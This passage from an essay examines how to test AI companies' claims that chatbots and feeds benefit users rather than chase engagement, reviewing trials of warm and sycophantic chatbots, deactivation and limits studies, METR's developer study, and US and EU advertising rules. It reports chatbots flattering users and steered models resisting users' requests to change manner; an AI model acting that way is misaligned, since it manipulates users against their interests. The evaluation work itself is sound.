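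However, few people keep adjusting such controls. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension that prompts people while they watch YouTube Shorts. (*Compass* is unrelated to the chatbot test of almost the same name.) If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest avoiding such clips. It then steers YouTube's algorithm by simulating clicks and viewing, and adds or removes videos itself. Fifteen people took part for ten days, some with these prompts and some with a version that left them to state their preferences and update the feed themselves.

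With the prompts, people refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times, compared with 0.14 times without them. Videos people wanted to see made up 49.3% of feeds and 58.7% of watch time in the group with prompts, and 20.3% and 21.0% in the group without. The group without prompts gave wanted videos barely more time than their share of the feed, so watch time alone would hardly have shown which videos they wanted. Fifteen people are too few to establish this in general, but the study measured both wants and viewing on a working feed, which the audit of Twitter did not.

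### Asking again about a chatbot's advice

The paired design also works for assistants, with answers in place of posts, as in the blind comparisons in PRISM-X. But people can usually judge a joke at once and may not know whether advice is good until they have followed it.

Suppose a woman asks two versions of a chatbot about a brown stain on her bedroom ceiling. One answers that it is probably old condensation and explains how to paint over it. The other answers that it might be a leak and suggests outlining the stain in pencil and checking whether it grows after rain. She reads both answers without knowing which version wrote which, and prefers the advice to paint because it settles the matter. A week later, after two days of rain, the stain has come through the fresh paint, and she wishes she had checked for a leak first.

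Her later answer is better informed, but she could only follow one piece of advice, so she doesn't know how the other would have turned out. Her answer also depends on luck, because the advice to paint would have looked fine in a dry week. A company could deal with both problems by giving each of many users one of the two pieces of advice at random, then asking everyone the same question immediately and again a week later. It would lose the advantage of having the same person judge both, but the weather would affect both groups equally.

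It would also lose some of the users. Suppose 100 people get each answer:

| | Advice to paint | Advice to use a pencil |
|---|---|---|
| Approve at once | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Reply a week later | 60 | 60 |
| Approve a week later | 27 of 60 | 42 of 60 |

Among those who replied, approval of the advice to paint has fallen to 45%, while 70% approve of the advice to use a pencil. But 40 of the 100 people in each group didn't reply. Depending on how many of them approved, total approval could be anywhere from 27 to 67 people for painting and from 42 to 82 for the pencil. The advice to paint could still be ahead if the people who didn't reply approved in the painting group and disapproved in the pencil group. A company that publishes a delayed rating should therefore also publish each group's response rate.

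*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) compared people's immediate ratings of a language model's answers with their later ratings of the same answers. Some people changed their minds after running the model's code or trying its ideas. Others did so after checking the answer against another model, a website or a person, or after a conversation or Slack message reminded them of it. When people tried the advice and it failed, they didn't always reject the whole answer.

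Some of these reasons are better evidence of quality than others. A user whose code crashes has learned something about the answer, but a friend who disagrees with the answer may be wrong. People's circumstances also change, as with the research agent's users who no longer wanted sections they had once asked for. A company that asks users again should therefore also ask them what changed.

It also needs a comparison group at every stage. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over several sessions, found that participants rated the chatbot as more competent over time, whether or not its answers were personalised. A company that followed only its own product might have mistaken this rise for proof that personalisation was working. The study also measured participants' regret over the information they had shared and the decisions they had made during the study, and found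 no clear difference between the personalised chatbots and the ordinary one. A company could add similar questions about regret to a delayed survey.

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so some researchers simulate them. *RLHS* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, trained models on feedback from evaluators who had first seen a simulated account of what happened next. In three advice-giving tasks, this served users' interests better than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction remained high. Experiments with people supported the result. But whoever writes the simulation chooses the outcome that evaluators see, such as whether it rains in the case of the woman with the stained ceiling. The researchers also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for situations with many stages or long-delayed effects.

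In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters compared human and AI answers to people seeking advice online, without knowing the source of each answer. For one of the rankings, they imagined the person following the advice for the next few months. This moves attention away from how pleasant an answer is to read, but the ranking is still a prediction by someone who won't experience the outcome.

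### Choosing the baseline

A good result in a paired test supports the claim that users prefer one version to the particular alternative tested, so its value depends heavily on that alternative. Twitter's algorithm only narrowly beat a list sorted by time, which is a weak alternative, and a chatbot company could choose an equally weak one by testing its latest model against an old one. To support a claim that a product serves users rather than engagement, the two versions should differ only in what the company trained or selected them for. Meta's three chatbots, which differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, nearly meet this condition. People outside the company can rarely build such a pair.

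The algorithm can also influence the chronological feed by changing whom users follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American X users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one began to follow more conservative accounts. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This estimate comes from the minority who ran a browser extension, but it points to a weakness in the audit of Twitter. If the algorithm had already shaped whom the audit's participants followed, their two timelines would have looked more alike, and the audit would have understated the algorithm's effect.

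The same problem can affect survey answers. Someone who has spent years seeing angry political posts may have come to want them, and a single survey would record that they want them but not how they came to. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the algorithm off for seven weeks didn't reverse the change in whom people followed, so even a fairly long break may not reveal what people would have wanted without the algorithm.

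Asking users about each item separately also doesn't measure whether they wanted to see so many. The man who watched videos in bed could honestly say he wanted to see each of the thirty clips and still wish he had stopped after five.

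## Randomised trials of longer use, withdrawal and self-chosen limits

The man who liked all thirty clips can say the next day whether he slept badly, but not whether a month without the app would have made him happier. To answer that kind of question, researchers follow people for weeks after randomly assigning them to use a particular version of a product, stop using it, or get a tool for limiting their use. These trials are the best available tests of benefit claims, but each compares the product with a different alternative.

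### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led PRISM-X, had earlier run an experiment on the effects of talking to a warm chatbot every weekday. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The friendliest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and gradually confided in the user. The coldest were formal and did none of this.

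The researchers could have instructed the model to be warm or cold, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. They trained a "steering vector" instead. This is a list of numbers, v, and they added a multiple of it to the numbers with which the model internally represents the text:

Steered representation = original representation + λ × v

The friendliest version had λ = 1, the coldest had λ = −1, and λ = 0 left the model unchanged. In simulated tests, strongly steered models kept their manner even when the user asked them to change it. Steering the model towards relationships also made it more sycophantic, so flattery rather than warmth may account for some of the results.

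The trial recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated government policy. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was. Once a week, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.

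These questions let the researchers separate two things that usually go together. Psychologists call the pleasure people get from an experience "liking" and the drive to have more of it "wanting". A gambler can want to play more and more while enjoying it less and less. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, in points on a 100-point scale or in standard deviations (SD):

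| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 points |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
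| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The advantage in engagement shrank because people came to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions, even though people felt less and less understood by them. A company that compared single conversations would have measured an advantage almost three times as large as the one that remained after a month. It would also have expected the warm versions to bring more people back, and it could not have learned from these figures that people were no healthier after a month with the warm versions than after a month with the cold ones.

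The trial was large enough for this null result to rule out all but very small average effects on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 SD). People who talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (−0.06 SD), yet they were more interested in AI companionship (by 7.5 points).

Averages can also hide people who react differently. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more but liking it less, and 45% as wanting and liking it more. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the model more but like it less. This estimate is rough because participants answered the question about sadness only four times and many may be in the wrong group.

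The evidence about wanting has other weaknesses. The researchers paid participants to turn up, so nobody could observe whether they would have come back by choice. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and people are often a little sad when something ends. As a check on these answers, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the study. Although 44% did, the warm versions received no more goodbyes on average than the cold ones. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as people in a separate study were after a single conversation, but the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random.

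Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5, and participants liked the warmest version less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28. If that is right, a company that tuned its chatbot for ratings still had reason to make it warmer, though it would have had no grounds to expect healthier users as a result.

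In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, a majority chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

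A company with these results could honestly make a preference claim about the sycophantic version, but would be wrong to make a benefit claim. People who enjoy their friends less have lost something, even if their friends behave as before and only their own standards have changed.

### Do heavy users do worse?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

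The first of the trial's two results comes from the random assignment. Neither the mode nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Fang and colleagues reported some differences between voice and text in the first version of their paper, in March 2025, so older news coverage may be out of date.

The absence of significant effects doesn't show that the versions were equally good. With 981 people, each mode had about 327 users. A comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD, or a somewhat smaller one if the researchers adjust for people's starting scores. The trial could therefore have missed effects several times larger than those Kirk and colleagues could rule out.

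The second result is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This correlation doesn't establish that heavy use caused harm, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone who loses her job in the second week may both chat more and feel worse by the fourth.

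The correlation weakens the case for the common practice of using engagement data as evidence of benefit. If time spent were a good sign of benefit, we would expect the heaviest users to be doing at least as well as the others. A company could still be helping people who would otherwise have felt even worse, but their long hours don't prove that it is.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists limits of the trial. Some participants had to discuss topics that didn't interest them or listen to a voice they wouldn't have chosen, 28 days may be too short for well-being to change, and the outcomes came mostly from surveys. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could compare versions of ChatGPT but not test whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

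### Better than what?

Some trials include people who don't use the product. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, the wellness app that never tried to hold on to testers who said goodbye. Students at several institutions who got the app became less lonely and felt more that they belonged, relative to those who didn't get it, but the standardised effects were tiny (−0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging). The researchers counted everyone they had given the app to, including people who hardly opened it, so the result doesn't just reflect enthusiastic users.

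The size of a benefit also depends on what the comparison group does. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companion apps, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, people texted every day with either an AI companion or a randomly assigned person, and texting with a person reduced loneliness more. The comparison was uneven, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may have had no memory of earlier conversations.

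A companion app could therefore truthfully advertise that it reduces loneliness more than YouTube does. A user with nobody to text might be better off with the app, but another user might be using it instead of texting a friend. Anwar and colleagues made the same point about recommendations.

### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also test a product by taking it away. Most people won't give it up for nothing, so researchers can ask how much they would need to be paid, as a measure of what the product is worth to them. If researchers only ask for a price, people may name a high one in the hope of being paid more. Economists avoid this problem with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure.

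Suppose $60 is the least a woman would accept to give up a social media app for four weeks. She writes down a price, and then a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she gets the full offer and must stay off the app. Otherwise she keeps the app and gets nothing. Her best choice is to write $60. If she writes $80 and the computer draws $70, she loses a deal she would have taken. If she writes $40 and the computer draws $50, she has to give up the app for less than it is worth to her. The researcher then has to check that she stays off the app.

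Random offers also create a trial. When two people would leave for the same price but only one is offered enough, chance alone determines who leaves, and the researcher can compare how they are doing a month later.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) used a simpler version of this design with AI assistants. The researchers recruited 2,895 people who mainly used ChatGPT, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. They randomly assigned them to abstain for one day or 14, and a browser extension blocked AI websites. Because everyone had agreed to the same terms and gave up AI for at least a day, the groups differed mainly in how long they abstained. People in the 14-day group became less lonely and more sociable.

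This is some of the most direct evidence on whether a general-purpose assistant makes its users better off, but it covers only part of their lives. Someone might see friends more during the two weeks but fall behind at work, and reasonably want ChatGPT back. The payment also excluded anyone who would have demanded more than $40, such as people who rely on AI for their jobs or feel most attached to it. Participants knew they were abstaining, so those who expected a break to help may have reported that it did.

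In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), 11 frequent users in South Korea gave up language models for four days and wrote at least five diary entries a day. A study this small, with no comparison group, can record what people miss but can't measure whether they are better off without the models.

The trial of AI assistants resembles earlier work on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for several weeks. Those who left reported somewhat better well-being than those who stayed, used Facebook less after the experiment, and asked for less money to leave it again.

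That last result is a problem for treating the price as a measure of benefit. If people ask for less money to give up the app once they have tried going without it, their first price may have included the pull of habit or an exaggerated fear of missing out. The woman who asked for $60 might have been happier without the app from the second week on, but she could not have known this in advance. Her price is better evidence than her minutes of use, because she had to weigh the app against money and had time to think, but it is still a forecast by someone who has not recently lived without the product.

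### When nobody wants to leave alone

A price can overstate a product's value even if people forecast perfectly. Take a student whose friends arrange everything on one app. She would be slightly happier if the app didn't exist, but as long as everyone else is on it, leaving would cut her off. In dollars a month, relative to some neutral point, her situation might be worth this to her:

| | Friends on the app | Friends off the app |
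|---|---|---|
| She is on the app | 10 | – |
| She is off the app | −40 | 20 |

She would need 10 − (−40) = $50 a month to leave the app by herself. A researcher who asked only about this would conclude that the app is worth $50 a month to her. But if everyone left, she would go from 10 to 20, so she would pay up to $10 a month for that. The two answers differ by $60 because the app makes her worse off as a non-user, since being off it is worth $20 to her when her friends are off it too and −$40 when they aren't. If 1,000 students all felt as she does, the usual method would put the app's benefit at $50,000 a month, although together they would be $10,000 a month better off without it.

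Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this pattern with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They asked students, with real money at stake, how much they valued leaving a platform by themselves and how much they valued having everyone leave together. By the standard measure, both platforms made users better off. That result reversed when the researchers counted the harm each platform does to people who don't use it. In the working paper, they wrote that large shares of active users would prefer that each platform didn't exist.

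A user can want to stay on a platform while others do and also prefer that it disappear. Both are preferences, but the survey question "Would you miss this app?" measures only the first. Return visits have the same limitation, as they do with other kinds of lock-in.

The result may not generalise beyond students, who live unusually close to their friends and share much of their social life with them. Being the only one to leave may be easier for older people. The second question is also hard to make believable. Researchers can pay any one person to leave an app, but they have to persuade participants that everyone might actually leave. People who doubt it may use the question to express an opinion about social media.

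Chatbots probably create weaker traps than social networks, since a person can use one even if none of their friends do. But a student who would prefer that nobody used AI for coursework may still feel forced to use it when classmates do. That student's subscription would be evidence that the chatbot is useful given what others are doing, but little evidence of whether its arrival was good for students.

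### Limits people set for themselves

Researchers can also let people keep using a product and offer them a way to limit their own use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in the policy brief *Digital addiction* that many people report spending more time on social media than they would prefer. Some may only be saying what they think they should, so choosing a binding limit is stronger evidence that a person wants to use a product less.

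In theory, people whose actions match their plans have no reason to set a limit, so someone who sets a timer on their viewing expects to watch for longer than they now want to. If they can't switch the timer off, the drop in their viewing roughly measures the gap between what they do and what they would endorse on reflection.

The same three economists measured this gap in a 2020 experiment, published as *Digital Addiction* (2022), which covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. According to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), 1,933 people took part. The economists gave some of them a phone function for setting daily limits on each app, which they usually couldn't override at once. They also paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period.

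Allcott and colleagues used the payment to test for habit. If scrolling today makes scrolling tomorrow more likely, people who cut down for money should keep using their phones less after the money stops, and they did. The researchers also tested whether people plan for habits, by telling them three weeks in advance whether they would be paid. Someone who understood their own habit would start cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. The researchers conclude that people give little thought to how habits form.

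The limits substantially reduced use, which suggests that people have trouble controlling it. The economists combined the results in a model to estimate how much use people would rather avoid. In a simplified example with invented numbers, paying people $2.50 for each hour they cut reduces use by 50 minutes a day, and their own limits reduce it by 20 minutes. If the effect of a payment is proportional to its size, $1 an hour would also reduce use by 20 minutes. The limits therefore have the same effect as a charge of $1 an hour, which is roughly how much more people value an hour of scrolling when the phone is in their hands than when they are making plans.

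Using their full model, which also includes habits, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on these apps, that would be about 37 minutes.

The estimate depends on the model and could be too high or too low. Participants were only partly aware of their self-control problems, so some probably set limits that were too loose, or none, and a phone limit doesn't stop anyone from opening a laptop. Both problems would make the demand for limits understate the gap. But people who join an experiment on phone use may be unusually worried about it, and some may have set strict limits because the researchers seemed to expect it. The pandemic may also have changed how people used their phones in 2020.

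Some evidence suggests that the limits helped. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* reports that people who got limits or payments said they were less likely to lose sleep over their phones or to use them to procrastinate. These are self-reports from people who knew which treatment they had received. The estimate also doesn't show that the other 69% of use was good for anyone, because the man in bed might sincerely plan to watch for half an hour a night and still be no better off.

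A company that offers limits can't conclude much from how few people use them, since most people leave optional settings alone, as they did with Meta's option to hide like counts. A reminder that people can dismiss with one tap is also a much weaker test than the limits in this experiment, because the impulse to keep watching can lead someone to dismiss it. It is more useful to compare people randomly offered a firm limit with people who were not. If use falls sharply among those offered the limit, many of the minutes they cut were ones they didn't want on reflection.

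### Developers who felt faster

All these trials rely heavily on people's own reports of their health, loneliness or sleep. For some products, researchers can check people's sense of benefit against an independent measure. METR, an organisation that studies the capabilities of AI systems, did this by measuring how long tasks took.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who worked on large public software projects. On average, they had five years' experience of their project. They listed 246 real pieces of work, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take. Only then did the researchers decide at random which ones they could use AI for. The developers recorded their own working time, and the researchers calculated the effect as

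S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers' work took 19% longer with AI than without it. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38%.

The developers didn't have to use AI when it was allowed, and with years of experience and plenty of feedback, they were better placed to judge whether it was helping than most users of most products. Their choice to use it was a revealed preference, and their later estimate was a considered answer given after weeks of use. If saving time was the benefit, both the choice and the estimate were misleading.

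Speed may not have been the only benefit. A tool can make work slower but less tiring, and a developer can reasonably prefer two easy hours to an hour and a half of hard work. But a company can use that defence only if it claims its product makes work more pleasant, and if it claims to save people time, it needs to measure how long the work takes.

The trial was small, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. It also tested tools from the first half of 2025, which are now well out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

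METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The experiment therefore tended to leave out the people and tasks that AI was expected to help most.

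The missing developers may be wrong about how much AI helps them, as the equally confident developers in the first trial were. But developers may be better at judging which tasks AI helps with more than at estimating how much time it saves. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial saving.

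This kind of selection can bias any trial that takes a product away. The people who value a product most are the least willing to give it up, whether for $40 a week or $50 an hour, and they become harder to recruit as the product grows more popular. The product may help these people most, or they may be the most dependent on it, and researchers can't tell which from a trial that leaves them out.

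## What a company would have to publish to support its claim

Outside researchers ran or helped run most of these trials, few of which tested a particular company's promise. A company that makes such a promise needs its own evidence. American advertising law already requires companies to have such evidence before making some claims.

### The American rule on advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, calls the necessary evidence a "reasonable basis". Under its policy statement (FTC, 1984), a firm breaks the law if it makes an objective claim about a product without this evidence, even if its ad only implies the claim. By "objective" the FTC means factual, so the term covers claims about conduct, benefits and a company's aims.

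How much evidence a firm needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. A firm must also have at least the evidence its ads mention, such as studies if an ad says "studies show". Claims about health benefits or safety need "competent and reliable scientific evidence", according to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*. A companion app that promised to relieve depression would clearly have to meet this standard, and one that promised "wellbeing" might have to as well.

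If a firm makes a claim without a reasonable basis, a good study done later doesn't undo the violation. The FTC may still consider the study when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek.

Firms don't need evidence for puffery, which the Association of National Advertisers (2024) describes as obvious exaggeration and other claims that nobody can measure. Tushnet (2019), a Harvard law professor, quotes an appeals court that recognised two forms: boasts that no reasonable buyer would rely on, and claims of superiority too vague to be more than opinion. She objects that courts have no evidence for their assumption that consumers don't rely on puffery.

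By this standard, OpenAI's statement that it builds ChatGPT to help people thrive is probably close to puffery. "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" looks more like a factual claim, since someone with access to the company's training signals and launch decisions could find that it was false. Context also matters, as ANA points out. A promise to help people thrive would be harder to dismiss as a boast if it appeared beside a chart of falling loneliness. A drawback of the rule is that a company can reduce the evidence it needs by making its claim vaguer.

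The FTC's recent AI cases have involved cruder claims. National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026) describes a marketing service called "Active Listening", which supposedly targeted ads using conversations picked up by people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring the three firms to pay $930,000. National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) reports that Air AI agreed to a ban on making earnings claims without adequate evidence. Neither case required the FTC to decide whether a product served its users or merely held their attention.

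Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the FTC now does less to restrict what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about their products' capabilities. In December 2025, for example, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose software could mass-produce customer reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation.

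Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that the FTC also opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, covering Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC is asking what the companies do to limit harm, which is a separate question from whether their advertising is true.

Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC, in a July 2026 proposal, warned companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with certain state laws. A similar argument could apply to a company that secretly steered its chatbot towards longer conversations, but the proposal doesn't address that case.

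### European rules and who they cover

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading claims about products but allows obvious exaggeration. Courts or authorities can require a company to provide evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. This power concerns what the company can prove once someone challenges the claim, whereas the American rule concerns what it knew when it made the claim.

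A second EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), gives outsiders access to some of the evidence. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this group on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated it (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The group now has 28 members, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

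OpenAI will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* explains that the company must also pay for a yearly outside audit and give data to approved researchers who study these risks. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission classed it as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million monthly users in the EU are only part of its audience. The Commission can also investigate the systems behind ChatGPT. A month of conversations about a divorce, with no web search, may or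 may not be covered.

Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that other assistants that search the web could be next. But a companion app that doesn't search the web or publish users' posts seems to belong to neither category, however many users it has.

Even for ChatGPT, the audit won't directly test OpenAI's public claims. Auditors check whether a company has met its duties under the DSA, and a company could meet them all while exaggerating how much it helps people. Researchers' access to data may be more useful. A researcher studying wellbeing could request records of how usage changed after an update, but these would include users' own later judgement only if OpenAI had asked for it.

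### What to disclose for each claim

Each of the four kinds of claim needs its own disclosure, and readers should also know what finding would count against it:

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: what the company builds the product for | Every source of reward in training and its weight; the launch criteria; a log of decisions where usage and users' later judgement conflicted | Time spent or retention usually decided the launch, or entered training through a signal chosen because it predicts them |
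| Conduct: what the product does | Conflict tests on each shipped version, with its hidden instructions, memory and notifications; the scoring rules; sample replies | Outsiders repeat the tests and find clearly more failures than the company reported |
| Preference: what users choose when suitably asked | A blind comparison with a version built for engagement, with a second survey weeks later and response rates for both groups | Users prefer the engagement version, or turn to it by the second survey |
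| Benefit: whether users are better off | A randomised trial with later follow-up that includes people who stopped using the product | Users do worse, or the trial rules out any gain large enough to matter |

Readers would learn the most about a company's objective from the log of conflicting decisions. Suppose a company tests 200 changes in a year, and 30 of them increase return visits but lower users' opinion of the product a month later. If it rejected 28 of those 30, it has good evidence that it puts users first. But a company that rejected only two and publicised both would look just as good to readers who saw only the publicity.

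The log should therefore include every conflict and the reason for each decision, since a company might reject a change because it costs too much to run. It should also report how many tests included a later survey, because a company that never surveys users a month later will find no conflicts to log.

All these disclosures go out of date, because a result for one version of a chatbot is weak evidence about the version that replaces it three months later. Each published claim should therefore include a version name and a date.

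### A trial of one claim

Suppose a company wants to say this about its assistant: "After three months, people are better off with our assistant than they would be with one built for engagement." It could test the claim as follows:

1. The company makes a second version with the same abilities and features but trains it with an extra reward for predicted return visits.
2. It recruits adults who agree to use one of the two versions for three months without knowing which. A computer assigns them at random.
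3. Before anyone starts, the company publishes the main outcome, the method of analysis and the result that would make it drop the claim.
4. Everyone answers a survey after one week and again after three months. People who have stopped using the assistant get the same payment for answering as everyone else.
5. An outside analyst receives the answers directly, keeps the list of who had which version, and has a contractual right to publish whatever the result is.

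The main outcome could be how users answer one question after three months, "How much better or worse off are you for having used this assistant?" The company could add other measures, such as sleep or an independent check of finished work, but it should say beforehand which measure will decide the result. If the two versions were equally good and the company tested 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck.

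The company then has to decide how many people it needs. For a comparison of two averages, the usual formula is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations (SD). The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning that the test will find a difference 5% of the time when there isn't one. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For a difference of 0.1 SD:

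n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

If 20% of participants drop out, the company has to recruit about 1,960 people per group (1,570 ÷ 0.8), or about 3,900 in total.

A difference of 0.1 SD is small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random user of the better version would give a higher answer than a random user of the other about 53% of the time. Changes to a feed's ranking usually have even smaller effects on wellbeing. To detect a difference of 0.05 SD, the company would need four times as many people, about 6,280 per group before allowing for dropout.

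A trial that finds no difference can still be informative. With 1,570 answers per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 SD on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore be good evidence against any effect much larger than 0.07 SD, and the company would have to drop a claim of substantial benefit.

Recruiting extra people makes up for the number who drop out, but those who drop out may still differ from those who stay. Suppose 20% of each group is missing and the company's version leads by 0.1 SD among those who answer. The lead disappears if the missing users of the company's version are on average 0.4 SD worse off than the missing users of the other version. The analyst should report the size of this gap so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.

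The trial also records how much people used each version, which helps show why one did better:

| Later judgement of the company's version | People used it less than the engagement version | People used it more than the engagement version |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Strong support: people got more out of less use | Supports the benefit, but an engagement-driven company might also have chosen this version |
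| About the same | Fails to support the claim as worded, though the engagement version's extra use gained people nothing | Counts against the claim: more use brought no gain |
| Worse | Counts against the claim: the product may simply be less useful | Strong evidence against the claim: the product held people longer and served them worse |

If people use the company's version more than the engagement version, the engagement version may have been badly made. The company should then build a better engagement version and repeat the trial before claiming success. It also has to decide before the trial which measure of use counts, because people might spend fewer hours with an assistant but open it more often.

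### The Sora pledge

OpenAI made an unusually testable promise when it launched Sora, an app for creating and sharing AI-generated videos, on 30 September 2025. Altman wrote in *Sora 2* that most users, looking back on the past six months, should "feel that their life is better for using Sora". If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would discontinue the service.

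The pledge specified an outcome, a period, a threshold and a consequence. Most of the statements in OpenAI's August 2025 post on ChatGPT specify none of these. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) added that the company was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and would periodically poll users on their wellbeing.

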